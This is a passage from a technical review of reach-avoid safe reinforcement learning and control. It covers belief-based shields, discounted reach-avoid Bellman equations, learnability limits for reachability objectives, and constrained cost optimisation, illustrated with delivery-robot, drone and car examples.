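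Many valid policies may exist. *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs With Boolean and Quantitative Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2019) presents an algorithm for finding one with a high expected reward. The algorithm starts from any valid policy and repeatedly improves that policy's expected reward. Whenever an improvement leads to a new belief, the algorithm checks that a valid policy exists from there.

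A designer who cares about the overall reach-avoid probability can instead maximise it directly. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, approximates the highest probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula, such as ¬F U G. In the cup example, this method would choose the left hand.

### Shields that work with beliefs

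Shielding is also harder when the state can't be observed directly. One cautious solution, by Carr and colleagues, ignores observation probabilities and considers only which states are possible. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, accept that this is sound but find that it may block too many actions to be useful. For instance, if a camera occasionally misclassifies an obstacle as open floor, such a shield can hardly ever rule out an obstacle.

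Using probabilities requires knowing how often the sensor is wrong, which in practice engineers must estimate from a limited number of labelled examples. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use a range for each error rate. After each observation, their shield computes a set that contains every belief consistent with those ranges. It permits an action only if, under every belief in the set, the probability that a shield with perfect vision would allow the action is at least β.

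In their worked example, there are two states and an action is safe only in state 1. The belief in state 1 is initially somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The shield then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. The shield allows the action if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6, although the true probability might well be above 0.6.

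Computing the exact set of beliefs takes too long, so the shield uses a simpler set that contains it. Using the larger set can only make the shield block more actions. The guarantee holds if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, which they might not if, say, the robot meets thicker fog than the data included. Across four test problems, including an aircraft that taxis by camera, this shield and its variants were safer than existing methods. But the version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and the faster version, which samples beliefs, has no such guarantee.

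An unfavorable observation can also leave a shield with no action to allow. If the kitchen robot's belief assigns probability 0.28 to a collision, and no action is acceptable after a collision, then every action is acceptable with probability at most 0.72. A shield with β = 0.8 would block them all, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case.

When there are several agents, each may see only part of the scene. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives each agent its own shield and reports that shielding can make the agents safer without making them worse at their tasks.

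## Learning from margins: the reach-avoid Bellman equation

The Bellman equation for the maximal reach-avoid probability gives a learning agent little information. The value is 1 in G and 0 in F, so a run that ends safely counts the same whether the robot missed a pedestrian by a centimetre or by ten metres. Control theorists use distances instead. The designer measures how far each state is from the goal and from danger, and the agent learns a value whose sign shows whether it can reach the goal safely.

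The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. As Hirsch and colleagues describe it, the designer usually starts by choosing a way to score whole trajectories so that the sign of the score shows whether the trajectory completes the task. A computer then finds the best score the controller can guarantee from each state against the worst possible disturbance, which can react to the controller's current action but can't foresee later ones. Because the classical grid computation can handle only a few state variables, Hsu and colleagues replaced it with reinforcement learning.

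### The best moment, judged by the worst so far

Their method needs two margin functions. The target margin l(s) is zero or negative exactly when s is in G, and the safety margin g(s) is positive exactly when s is in F. For the delivery robot, l could be the distance in metres to the edge of the dock, counted as negative once the robot is inside. The safety margin g could be a required clearance minus the distance to the nearest person. If the clearance is half a metre and the nearest person is 2.5 metres away, g is −2. (F then includes near misses as well as contact.)

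Suppose for now that each action has only one possible outcome. The value of a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

min over t of max{l(sₜ), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(sₜ)}

For each possible arrival time t, the maximum is the worst of the target margin at t and all the safety margins up to t. The minimum over t is the value for the best arrival time. The formula does not add margins over time, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a collision.

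Here is a robot that drives two metres per step, passes someone on the way, and stops in the dock:

| Step | Target margin l | Safety margin g | Worst g so far | Larger of l and worst g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The smallest number in the last column is −0.5, so that is the trajectory's value. An entry in this column can be zero or negative only if the robot is in G at that step and has not been in F before, so a value of zero or less means success. The size of the value here means that the robot's closest pass left half a metre more than the required clearance.

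If the person at step 1 had been 0.3 metres away, g would have been 0.2 there, and the last entry would have been 0.2 instead of −0.5. The robot would still have reached the dock, but the positive value would mark the run as a failure. A near miss after step 3 would not change the value, because the minimum still includes the entry for step 3.

### From trajectories to a Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the lowest value that any sequence of actions can achieve from s. At each state the trajectory either counts as finished now, which gives max{l(s), g(s)}, or continues to a next state s′, which gives max{g(s), V(s′)}. The present safety margin appears in both because it counts either way. Taking the better option and moving g(s) outside gives the equation of Hsu and colleagues:

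V(s) = max{g(s), min{l(s), minₐ V(s′)}}

where s′ is the state to which action a leads. The robot's trajectory gives the same answer when we work backwards through it. The value is −1 in the dock, and also −1 at step 2. At step 1 it rises to −0.5 because of the person nearby, and it stays at −0.5 at step 0.

The reach-avoid set consists of the states where V is zero or negative. But an agent that solves this equation by repeated updating may get the wrong set. Imagine a robot whose motor has died five metres from the dock, with nobody near it, so that l = 5 and g = −2 forever. Its true value is 5. The equation, however, reduces to

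v = max{−2, min{5, v}}

and every number from −2 to 5 satisfies it. An agent that starts with the guess −1 will keep that guess however often it updates, and will conclude that a robot with a dead motor can reach the dock. The "wait" action caused the same trouble in the equation for probabilities.

The update is not a contraction, because the guesses −1 and 1 stay two apart however many times we apply it. A contraction brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor each time, so all guesses end up at the same answer.

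### Discounting on the side of caution

Hsu and colleagues repair the equation with a discount factor, which they interpret as the probability that the run continues for another step. If the run stops now, its value is max{l(s), g(s)}. Weighting the two cases gives the discounted reach-avoid Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)} + γ max{g(s), min{l(s), minₐ V(s′)}}

This update is a contraction for every γ below 1. For the robot with the dead motor and γ = 0.9, the equation becomes v = 0.5 + 0.9v, at least for guesses between −2 and 5. Its only solution is 5, the correct value. Two guesses that start 2 apart are 1.8 apart after one update and 1.62 apart after two.

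The repair changes the values of other states, though. With γ = 0.9, the successful trajectory in the table has these values, again working backwards:

- Step 3: −1
- Step 2: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8
- Step 1: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.15
- Step 0: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−0.15) = 0.365

The value at the start is now positive, so the equation wrongly excludes a start state from which the robot succeeds. With γ = 0.95, the value is −0.06 and the state is back in the set. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.41, close to the true value of −0.5.

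Hsu and colleagues prove that the error always goes in this direction. For any γ below 1, the discounted reach-avoid set contains only states from which the system can succeed, and raising γ can add states but never remove any. This is because stopping now is never better than having the choice to stop or continue, so extra weight on stopping now can only raise a state's value, which makes the state look worse. As γ approaches 1, the discounted set comes arbitrarily close to the true one, provided that the true set has an interior and V is not flat anywhere along that set's boundary.

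An earlier equation for safety alone, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues published in 2019, does not have this property. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of it. With the signs used here, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max{g(s), minₐ V(s′)}

Without discounting, the value would be the worst safety margin the system will ever have. Discounting gives extra weight to the present margin, which makes the future look safer than it is. A car sliding towards a distant wall may get a negative value, which indicates safety, even though it is bound to crash. Stopping early can miss a later success in a reach-avoid problem or a later failure in a safety problem.

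The reach-avoid equation can also account for an opponent, such as another vehicle or a gust of wind. Hsu and colleagues replace minₐ V(s′) with the minimum over the agent's actions of the maximum of V(s′) over the opponent's actions. The resulting value is negative only if the agent can succeed whatever the opponent does.

### Learning the values from experience

An agent that doesn't know the transitions can learn with a form of Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

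Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[(1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)} + γ max{g(s), min{l(s), minₐ′ Q(s′,a′)}} − Q(s,a)]

The innermost minimum runs over the next actions a′, because low values are good. (Hsu and colleagues write a maximum there in their Q-learning rule, but their Bellman equation has a minimum.) The learned policy takes the action with the lowest Q. With finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

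For larger problems, Hsu and colleagues used a neural network, to which the convergence proof does not apply. They found that training was extremely slow when γ started as high as 0.99. When they raised γ gradually, the learned sets grew towards the true one, with some errors near the boundary.

### Margins against a sum of costs

In the first comparison, the point in the rectangle had to steer past three obstacles to its target. One set of networks learned from the margins, and another from an ordinary discounted sum of costs, with −1 for reaching the target, a penalty for touching an obstacle or leaving the rectangle, and 0 otherwise. Each method had 50 training runs of 400,000 updates.

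With a penalty of 1, the sum of costs produced a decent policy, but its success rate levelled off below the margin method's. With a penalty of 0.1, it learned much more slowly. Its trajectories also often passed close to obstacles. The margin method's trajectories stayed farther away, as one would expect, since only that method distinguishes narrowly missing an obstacle from missing it by a lot.

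However, the two methods used different discount factors, 0.95 for the sum of costs and 0.9999 for the margins. With γ = 0.95, a target 60 steps away is worth only about 5% of its full value, which must make distant targets harder to learn about. Hsu and colleagues don't report how the sum performed with a higher γ, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference is due to the margins.

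A second layout had two thin obstacles below the target. When training episodes continued after a collision, the sum of costs gave correct results only near the target. Ending each episode at the first collision helped at the sides, but in the middle the point still ran into the obstacles. The margin method gave correct results almost everywhere.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that a sum of costs is only a proxy for the requirement, whereas the margins encode it exactly. That is a fair objection when episodes continue after a collision, because the benefit of a shortcut can outweigh a small collision penalty. But if collisions end the episode and nothing is random, solving the sum-of-costs problem exactly should also find a safe route wherever one exists. In that case, the failures in the middle seem to be failures of learning. Hsu and colleagues also suggest this, explaining that the value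 changes so abruptly at the obstacles that information about the target hardly reaches the region below them.

### False successes

The other tests measure how reliable the sign of the learned value is. A false success is a state where the network's value predicts success but the learned policy fails. A false failure is the opposite error.

| Task | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
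| Car that turns quickly | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns slowly | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The car moves at a constant speed and has to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The lander, from a standard simulated test problem, has to fly into a target region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. In the pursuit game, one car tries to reach a target while a second, identical car tries to catch the first. The state has three variables for the single car and six for the other two tasks.

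With exact values, none of these false successes should occur, because the theorem guarantees that the discounted set errs on the side of caution. But the theorem covers only the exact solution, which a neural network approximates. In three of the four tasks, the network's false successes, the dangerous kind of error, were clearly more common than its false failures. In the two harder tasks, roughly a fifth or more of the predicted successes were wrong, if the rates are shares of predicted successes.

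### Simulating before acting

Hsu and colleagues therefore propose running the learned policy from a given state in a simulator to see whether it succeeds, instead of relying on the network's value. For both cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. The zero shows what the method guarantees if the simulator is accurate. It is not really an experimental finding, since the prediction and the result come from the same policy in the same simulator.

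The same check can supervise another policy, such as one trained to drive fast. Before the car takes each action, the simulator tests whether the learned reach-avoid policy would still succeed from the next state. If it would, the car takes the action. Otherwise, the car follows the reach-avoid policy. If the car starts in a state where the reach-avoid policy succeeds, it will always have a working fallback.

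A car can pass the check at every step while circling forever in safe territory, because the check only requires that it could go to the target next. To make sure the car reaches the target, the designer has to add a deadline or some other rule that eventually gives control to the reach-avoid policy.

With an opponent, the simulator also has to predict what the opponent will do, so a simulated success against one opponent is weak evidence of success against a cleverer one. In the pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues first simulated the learned attacker against the learned defender. They then let the defender try up to 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) fixed sequences of turns against the same attacker. In 33% of the sampled states from which the attacker had won the first simulation, at least one of these sequences defeated it. Some of the winning defences looked odd, and probably led to positions that were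 rare in the attacker's training.

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) offers a more thorough check. It simulates the learned policy without disturbances, then calculates how far any disturbance within a known bound could push the system off course at each step. If every state within that distance is safe, and at some step every such state is also in the target set, the start state and a small neighbourhood around it pass. The check covers all these disturbances at once and is fast enough to run ten times a second during operation. It may reject good start states because it overestimates the distances.

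In their main test, a small drone had to overtake another on the way through a gate. In simulation, the learned policy succeeded from 88.9% of the start states that its own value function classed as successful, and from all of the sampled start states that passed the check. In real flights, the drone overtook successfully from all 50 tested start states that had passed the check, excluding a few crashes that they attribute to low batteries and motion-tracking failures. The model doesn't include such failures, so these crashes don't contradict the guarantee, but they show that it doesn't cover every way a real drone can crash.

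### Discounting without moving the boundary

Li and colleagues also changed the equation itself. Instead of mixing in the value of stopping now, they multiply every margin at step t by γᵗ. With the signs used here, and leaving out the disturbance, this gives

V(s) = max{g(s), min{l(s), γ minₐ V(s′)}}

Multiplying a number by γᵗ never changes its sign, so the set of states with a negative value is exactly the reach-avoid set for every γ between 0 and 1. The update is still a contraction. For the trajectory in the table, γ = 0.9 gives −0.45 at the start, where the equation of Hsu and colleagues gave 0.365. Training can use a fixed γ instead of raising it towards 1 in stages, which should save computing time.

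A low γ causes a different problem in practice. The robot with the dead motor now has a value of exactly 0, so only negative values can count as success. With γ = 0.9, a robot that needs 50 steps to get one metre inside the dock has a value of about −0.005 at best, which a neural network can easily confuse with 0. Li and colleagues found that low discount factors made the learned set too small for this reason, while high ones could make the value function discontinuous and training unstable. They settled on 0.95 for their drones.

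Their policy succeeded more often than methods that use a Lagrangian penalty. In the drone race, it succeeded 88.9% of the time, against 80.1% for the best of those methods. In a simulated highway task, it succeeded 99.2% of the time, against 95.7% for the best constrained method. The start states came from the reach-avoid set that their own method learned, which probably favoured it.

Later work extends the idea to continuous time. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, prove that the sign is exact there too, for any discount rate and against worst-case disturbances. They add a second method for systems that must stay safe after arrival and settle in a part of the target where they can remain. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*,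 do the same for tasks that involve only reaching or only avoiding. For reach-avoid problems, the two equations just described already had both a contraction and the exact meaning, although El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues write that earlier work achieved only one or the other.

### Building longer tasks

Many tasks have more than one goal. Suppose the robot has to visit two docks, in either order, without ever hitting anyone. As with reaching and avoiding, it isn't enough to solve the task for each dock separately, because a single policy has to visit both.

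Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, treat tasks with two requirements, such as reaching two targets, or reaching one target and staying safe forever. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, extend the approach to a large class of temporal-logic formulas. For the two docks, their method first computes V₁ and V₂, the values of reaching each dock and staying safe forever. The full task is then a single reach-avoid problem with a new target margin:

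min{max{l₁(s), V₂(s)}, max{l₂(s), V₁(s)}}

The robot reaches this new target when it is at one dock and can still get safely to the other. With n docks, the method needs 2ⁿ − 1 values. One network can learn these values together, but their number still limits how many goals the method can handle. Tasks that repeat forever, such as a patrol, need another equation, in which each goal's value depends on the next goal's and the last goal's depends on the first's. The method was tested on real drones and a four-legged robot.

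Hirsch and colleagues generalise the task differently. Their system must either reach a target by a deadline or be in a second set of states at the deadline, and it must stay safe until it has done one or the other. For example, the robot might have to deliver its parcel by five o'clock or be back in its charging bay at five. The second set can also be the states from which the system can complete a later task, so a designer can chain tasks at fixed times.

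### When outcomes are random

All of these equations assume either that actions have deterministic outcomes or that an opponent chooses the outcome. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* points out that such methods address bounded or adversarial disturbances, not reach-avoid probabilities.

It is easy to write an equation for random outcomes by replacing V(s′) with its expected value. Rao and colleagues do this in their safety equation, which they then combine with a task reward. But the sign of the result no longer has a clear meaning. Take the crowded corridor from the mailroom, where the robot reaches G with probability 0.90 and F with probability 0.10. If the value is −1 in G and 8 in F, the expected value without discounting is

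0.90 × (−1) + 0.10 × 8 = −0.1

The negative sign suggests success, although one run in ten ends in a collision. If the designer scales the safety margin so that its value in F is 10 instead of 8, the result is +0.1 and the corridor counts as a failure, even though G, F and the robot's chances have not changed.

The form with an opponent avoids this dependence on scale, but it ignores the probabilities, so it rules out both the corridor and the detour.

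## Learning reach-avoid probabilities: discounting and limits on learning

When outcomes are random, an agent can learn the reach-avoid probability itself, which doesn't depend on how the designer scales a margin. It is the expected value of a simple return, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can estimate it in principle. But most of these algorithms discount future rewards, which can make the riskier of two routes look better. Without a discount or a deadline, no fixed amount of experience guarantees a good policy in every environment.

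### Success as a return

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 when it enters G and 0 otherwise, and the run ends when the agent enters G or F. Without discounting, the return is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so a policy's expected return equals its reach-avoid probability, which is 0.90 for the corridor and 0.952 for the detour.

In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira prove an exact version of this for tasks with a deadline. Earlier formulations write success as a product of terms, one for each state on the way, and standard learning algorithms can't use a product because they add rewards up. Hoshino and Nakahira turn it into a sum as follows:

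1. They add the remaining time to the state.
2. They make G and F absorbing.
3. They pay a reward of 1 at the deadline if the system is in G, and nothing before then, with γ = 1.

Since the system can't leave G or F, it is in G at the deadline if and only if it entered G in time without entering F first. So every policy's expected return equals its probability of success by the deadline. Because the state includes the remaining time, a stationary policy can use it to choose between the corridor and the detour. The Bellman equation also has only one solution, because even a robot that waits moves to a state with less time left.

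This result assumes little more than fixed time steps and sets G and F that don't overlap. A second theorem, under stronger assumptions, shows that as the steps get shorter, the value approaches the solution of a partial differential equation for the reach-avoid probability in continuous time. The state space must be bounded, the sets must have smooth boundaries, and the noise must push the system in every direction. The designer must also blur the edge of G slightly so that the value doesn't jump there.

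### How accurate the learned probabilities are

The differential equation gives a neural network a second source of feedback, because its output should satisfy the equation even in states the agent never visits. Hoshino and Nakahira start with ordinary reinforcement learning and gradually add a penalty for violating the equation.

The first test has a known answer. A point on a line, pushed about by noise, has to pass a mark before time runs out, and there is no unsafe set. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a good policy in all ten training runs, but its probability estimates were less accurate than those of the better alternatives. The equation-based method failed in six of ten runs, in which its networks settled on nearly trivial functions that satisfy the equation quite well but are useless as estimates. The combined method found near-optimal policies in all ten runs, and its estimates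 were about as accurate as those from the equation-based method's four successful runs.

In the second test, a simulated car must enter a controlled drift without spinning out or leaving the road. Including the remaining time, the state has eight variables, which is too many for an ordinary grid. Hoshino and Nakahira compared the learned probabilities with success rates in simulation. Their method had a mean squared error of 0.0586, against 0.0636 and 0.0657 for two versions of ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain came from states far from those the ordinary agent visited. Ordinary reinforcement learning was more accurate near the states its agent visited.

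A mean squared error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.24, which is far too large for checking a required probability such as 0.95. The second theorem also may not strictly apply to this test, because the state includes the road's friction, which stays constant during a run and isn't affected by the noise.

### What a late success is worth

With a discount, standard methods such as Q-learning score a run that first reaches its target at step k as γᵏ, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, point out. The value v of a policy π then satisfies an equation that Pan and colleagues take from earlier work:

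- v(s) = 1 if s is in G
- v(s) = 0 if s is in F
- v(s) = γ Σ π(a|s) p(s′|s,a) v(s′) otherwise

A success after 200 steps counts as 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134 when γ is 0.99, and as 0.819 when γ is 0.999. Since γᵀ is at most 1, v is a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability.

Because v is a lower bound on the true probability, a policy meets a requirement of 0.95 if v at the start state is at least 0.95 for some γ. Pan and colleagues also give a converse: if the true probability is strictly above the requirement, v meets the requirement for some γ below 1. For the detour and a requirement of 0.95, γ has to be about 0.9996.

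But the bound can mislead an agent that uses it to choose between policies. Let w be the discounted value of the passage on the detour. The earlier equation for the passage then becomes

w = γ(0.20 + 0.79w), which gives w = 0.20γ/(1 − 0.79γ)

The robot reaches the passage in one step, so the detour has value γw at the mailroom door. The corridor has value 0.90γ.

| γ | Corridor | Detour |
|---|---|---|
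| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.723 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.947 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.952 |

At γ = 0.9 the riskier route wins easily. (The CMDP rewards for the same γ were slightly higher because they left the first step undiscounted, but the order was the same.) The detour is better when w exceeds 0.90, which means

0.20γ > 0.90(1 − 0.79γ), or γ > 0.90/0.911 ≈ 0.988

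The right γ depends on probabilities that the agent is supposed to be learning. A designer who already knew these probabilities could choose γ = 0.99. Now suppose people and robot both move more slowly, so that each step in the passage reaches G with probability 0.02 and F with probability 0.001. The detour still succeeds with probability 0.952, but the agent now prefers it only if γ is above 0.9988. If both probabilities are ten times smaller still, γ has to be above 0.9998.

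Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no discounted reward avoids this problem. They give a small set of states and actions where, for every discounted reward, there are transition probabilities under which a policy can maximise the reward without maximising the probability of reaching the goal. This holds for any γ below 1, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Their proof also compares a quick route that occasionally fails with a slow one that is certain to arrive, and makes the slow route slower until the discount outweighs its reliability. Long-run average rewards don't have this defect, which is consistent with the equivalence that Omidi and colleagues proved.

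### Few successes to learn from

Rewarding only arrival also makes learning slow. The reward is always zero outside G, so the agent learns nothing about the goal until a run reaches it. A robot that stops one metre short of the dock gets the same reward as one that never leaves the mailroom. If random exploration reaches the dock once in 10,000 runs, the other 9,999 provide no information about which direction to try.

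The discount makes this worse. At γ = 0.9, a success 200 steps away has a discounted value of less than a billionth, which a neural network can't distinguish from zero. Raising γ helps, but Pan and colleagues warn that an algorithm free to choose γ can satisfy the equation by setting it close to 0, which makes the value nearly zero everywhere outside G. They also note that an agent minimising energy or some other cost may learn to stay near the start, since moving adds to that cost and has never brought a reward. Their own algorithm uses graded functions of the state, much like margins, and corrects for the discount.

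Hoshino and Nakahira faced the same difficulty with the drifting car, even without a discount. When they started runs from a wide range of states, most ended before the car reached the drift, and training made little progress. They therefore trained first from states close to the target and widened the range once the car could recover from those.

### Two buildings that look the same

Better exploration can't remove a more basic limit on what any algorithm can conclude from its samples. The usual learning guarantee, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires the learned policy's value to be within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since the agent doesn't know them.

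Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a temporal-logic objective allows such a guarantee only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. The formula ¬F U G does not meet this condition because it sets no deadline for reaching G.

Their proof uses pairs of nearly identical MDPs. For example, the robot might be waiting in front of two lifts, calling one of them at each step. The lift arrives with a small probability p; otherwise the robot keeps waiting. In one building, lift A goes to the dock and lift B goes to a basement with no way out. In the other building, the destinations are swapped. Always calling the lift to the dock succeeds with probability 1, and always calling the other succeeds with probability 0.

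Until a lift arrives, the robot has no evidence about which building it is in. Whatever rule it uses to guess, in at least one of the buildings it will be wrong at least half the time. The probability that no lift arrives in N calls is (1 − p)ᴺ, so in that building the robot fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, this is 230 calls if p is 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Because p can be any positive number, no fixed N is enough for every pair of buildings. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on this example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more and more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy.

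Alur and colleagues independently reached a similar result, and their proof covers safety alone. Suppose the robot can park beside the door or in a bay, but doesn't know which of the two carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at each step. Over unlimited time, parking in the wrong place leads to a collision with probability 1, while the other place carries no risk. Yet thousands of samples from the two places will probably look the same.

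Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if a policy that is optimal in a slightly inaccurate model is still nearly optimal in the real system. Discounted rewards are robust in this sense, but safety, reachability and long-run average-reward objectives are not. Rewriting a safety or reachability task as an average-reward task therefore doesn't make it easier to learn.

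Even checking a finished policy from samples can be impossible. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, consider a fixed policy that is supposed to reach its target with probability 1 from every state. A certificate assigns each state a non-negative number, such as the expected number of steps remaining, that falls on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the target. They prove that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a valid certificate or to check a proposed one. In their three-state example, progress depends on a single rare transition, and until it is observed, the data are equally consistent with a policy that stays stuck forever.

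With a deadline, by contrast, checking a policy is easy. A standard bound shows that about 18,500 independent runs are enough to estimate its success rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the transition probabilities are.

### What restores the guarantee

A deadline also makes it possible to learn a good policy, because very rare transitions hardly affect the result. Within n steps, a lift arrives with probability at most np. If np is below ε, even a robot that calls the wrong lift is within ε of the best policy. Otherwise, p is at least ε/n, and the robot can calculate how many calls it needs. Yang and colleagues prove that every objective with a fixed deadline is learnable in this way when there are finitely many states and actions.

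If the task has no deadline, it is enough to know p_min, a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The agent can then rule transitions out. In the running example, the smallest positive probability is 0.01. A robot that knows this and has tried "wait" 459 times without leaving the mailroom door can be 99% sure that waiting never moves it from there. Knowing p_min also removes the obstacle that Akshay and colleagues found. Their method learns a model of the system and uses the model's expected arrival times as the certificate. The certificate is valid for the real system if the model is accurate enough. In their experiments, the certificates often remained valid even when the model was less accurate than the theorem requires.

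A bound on time can serve the same purpose. The average wait for a lift is 1/p, so an upper limit on the wait gives a lower limit on p. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) assumes a limit L on the "expected conditional distance", roughly the average number of steps to the target in runs that reach it. The algorithm then treats the task as one with a deadline of 2(L + 1)/ε steps. For the detour, L is about 5.8, so an error of ε = 0.01 requires a deadline of about 1350 steps, although 21 would be enough. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) relies on a different time, roughly how long a run takes to show the behaviour it will repeat forever.

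Designers often know neither p_min nor a time limit. Palasamudram and colleagues have the agent guess p_min and keep lowering the guess. In stage k, their algorithm sets the guess to 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. The guess eventually falls below the true p_min, and from then on both bounds hold at every stage.

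There are also only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, any stage that stays within that error must return an optimal policy. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. In the running example the gap is 0.052 and p_min is 0.01, so the guarantee applies from stage 7.

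The agent can't know that it has reached this stage, so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. In tests on nine benchmark problems, policy quality typically stopped changing at stage 2. On one of these problems, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so for many stages the agent had a good policy without proof that it was good.

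### Whether a discounted CMDP escapes the problem

Discounting restores learnability too. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change a run's score by more than ε. If reaching the target at step T scores γᵀ and γ is 0.9, nothing after step 44 can change the score by more than 0.01. Without a discount, no such number of steps exists for small ε, because a run that has scored 0 so far can still score 1 at any later time.

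A discounted CMDP is therefore learnable from a number of samples that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. For an agent that can sample any state-action pair, *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) lists this number as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) per pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

But discounting works by changing the objective. At γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, calling the right lift has a discounted value of only about 0.0001, so an algorithm that always calls the wrong lift is within 0.0001 of the best value, although it never delivers a parcel. The same flaw appears in the parking problem. The dangerous place has a discounted cost of about 0.0001, which satisfies a budget of 0.001, but a robot parked there at one step per second has a 63% chance of a collision within twelve days. In the running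 example with γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises the discounted success score will quite reliably learn to take the corridor, which is the riskier route, and more data will only make it more certain of that choice.

Discounting doesn't necessarily reduce the number of samples needed, either. Wagner and colleagues show that the task is learnable without a discount if the designer knows a limit B on how long the system takes, on average, to settle into its final behaviour. About B/ε² samples per state and action are then enough to maximise the probability of reaching G under a cap on the probability of entering F. In the running example B is about 5.8, which gives 58,000 samples for ε = 0.01, while the formula for discounted CMDPs gives ten billion at γ = 0.99. This comparison is rough, because the discounted formula also covers tasks that give a reward at every step.

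A designer without such knowledge can set a deadline equal to the robot's service life. The learned value is then an actual probability over a period that matters, whereas discounting with γ = 0.99 gives little weight to anything after the first few hundred steps. A long deadline doesn't make rare dangers easier to find, though. For a robot that has to stay parked safely for a million steps, telling the two parking places apart with 95% confidence still takes at least 2.3 million samples.

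## Optimising cost or reward while meeting a reach-avoid requirement

Several policies may meet the same reach-avoid requirement, and the designer will usually prefer some to others. Suppose the cost to minimise is battery charge, and the delivery robot uses one unit per step. The corridor then uses 1 unit and the detour about 5.8 on average. If the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.90, both routes qualify and the corridor uses less charge. If the threshold is 0.95, the robot must take the detour in most runs, but it can take the corridor in one out of 22. Compared with always taking the detour, this lowers the success probability to exactly 0.95 and the average charge used to about 5.5.

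The minimum-cost reach-avoid problem is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost among those with a reach-avoid probability of at least p. Earlier methods kept reward as the objective and replaced the CMDP's average budget with a stricter safety condition, but they did not require the agent to reach a goal.

### A safety condition for every start state

A car should keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment, not on average over a trip. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection to expected-cost budgets and impose a separate condition on each start state instead. They assume that every action has only one possible outcome. With the safety margin g, which is positive exactly in F, the safety value of a policy is the worst margin it will ever meet:

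V_g(s) = max over t of g(sₜ)

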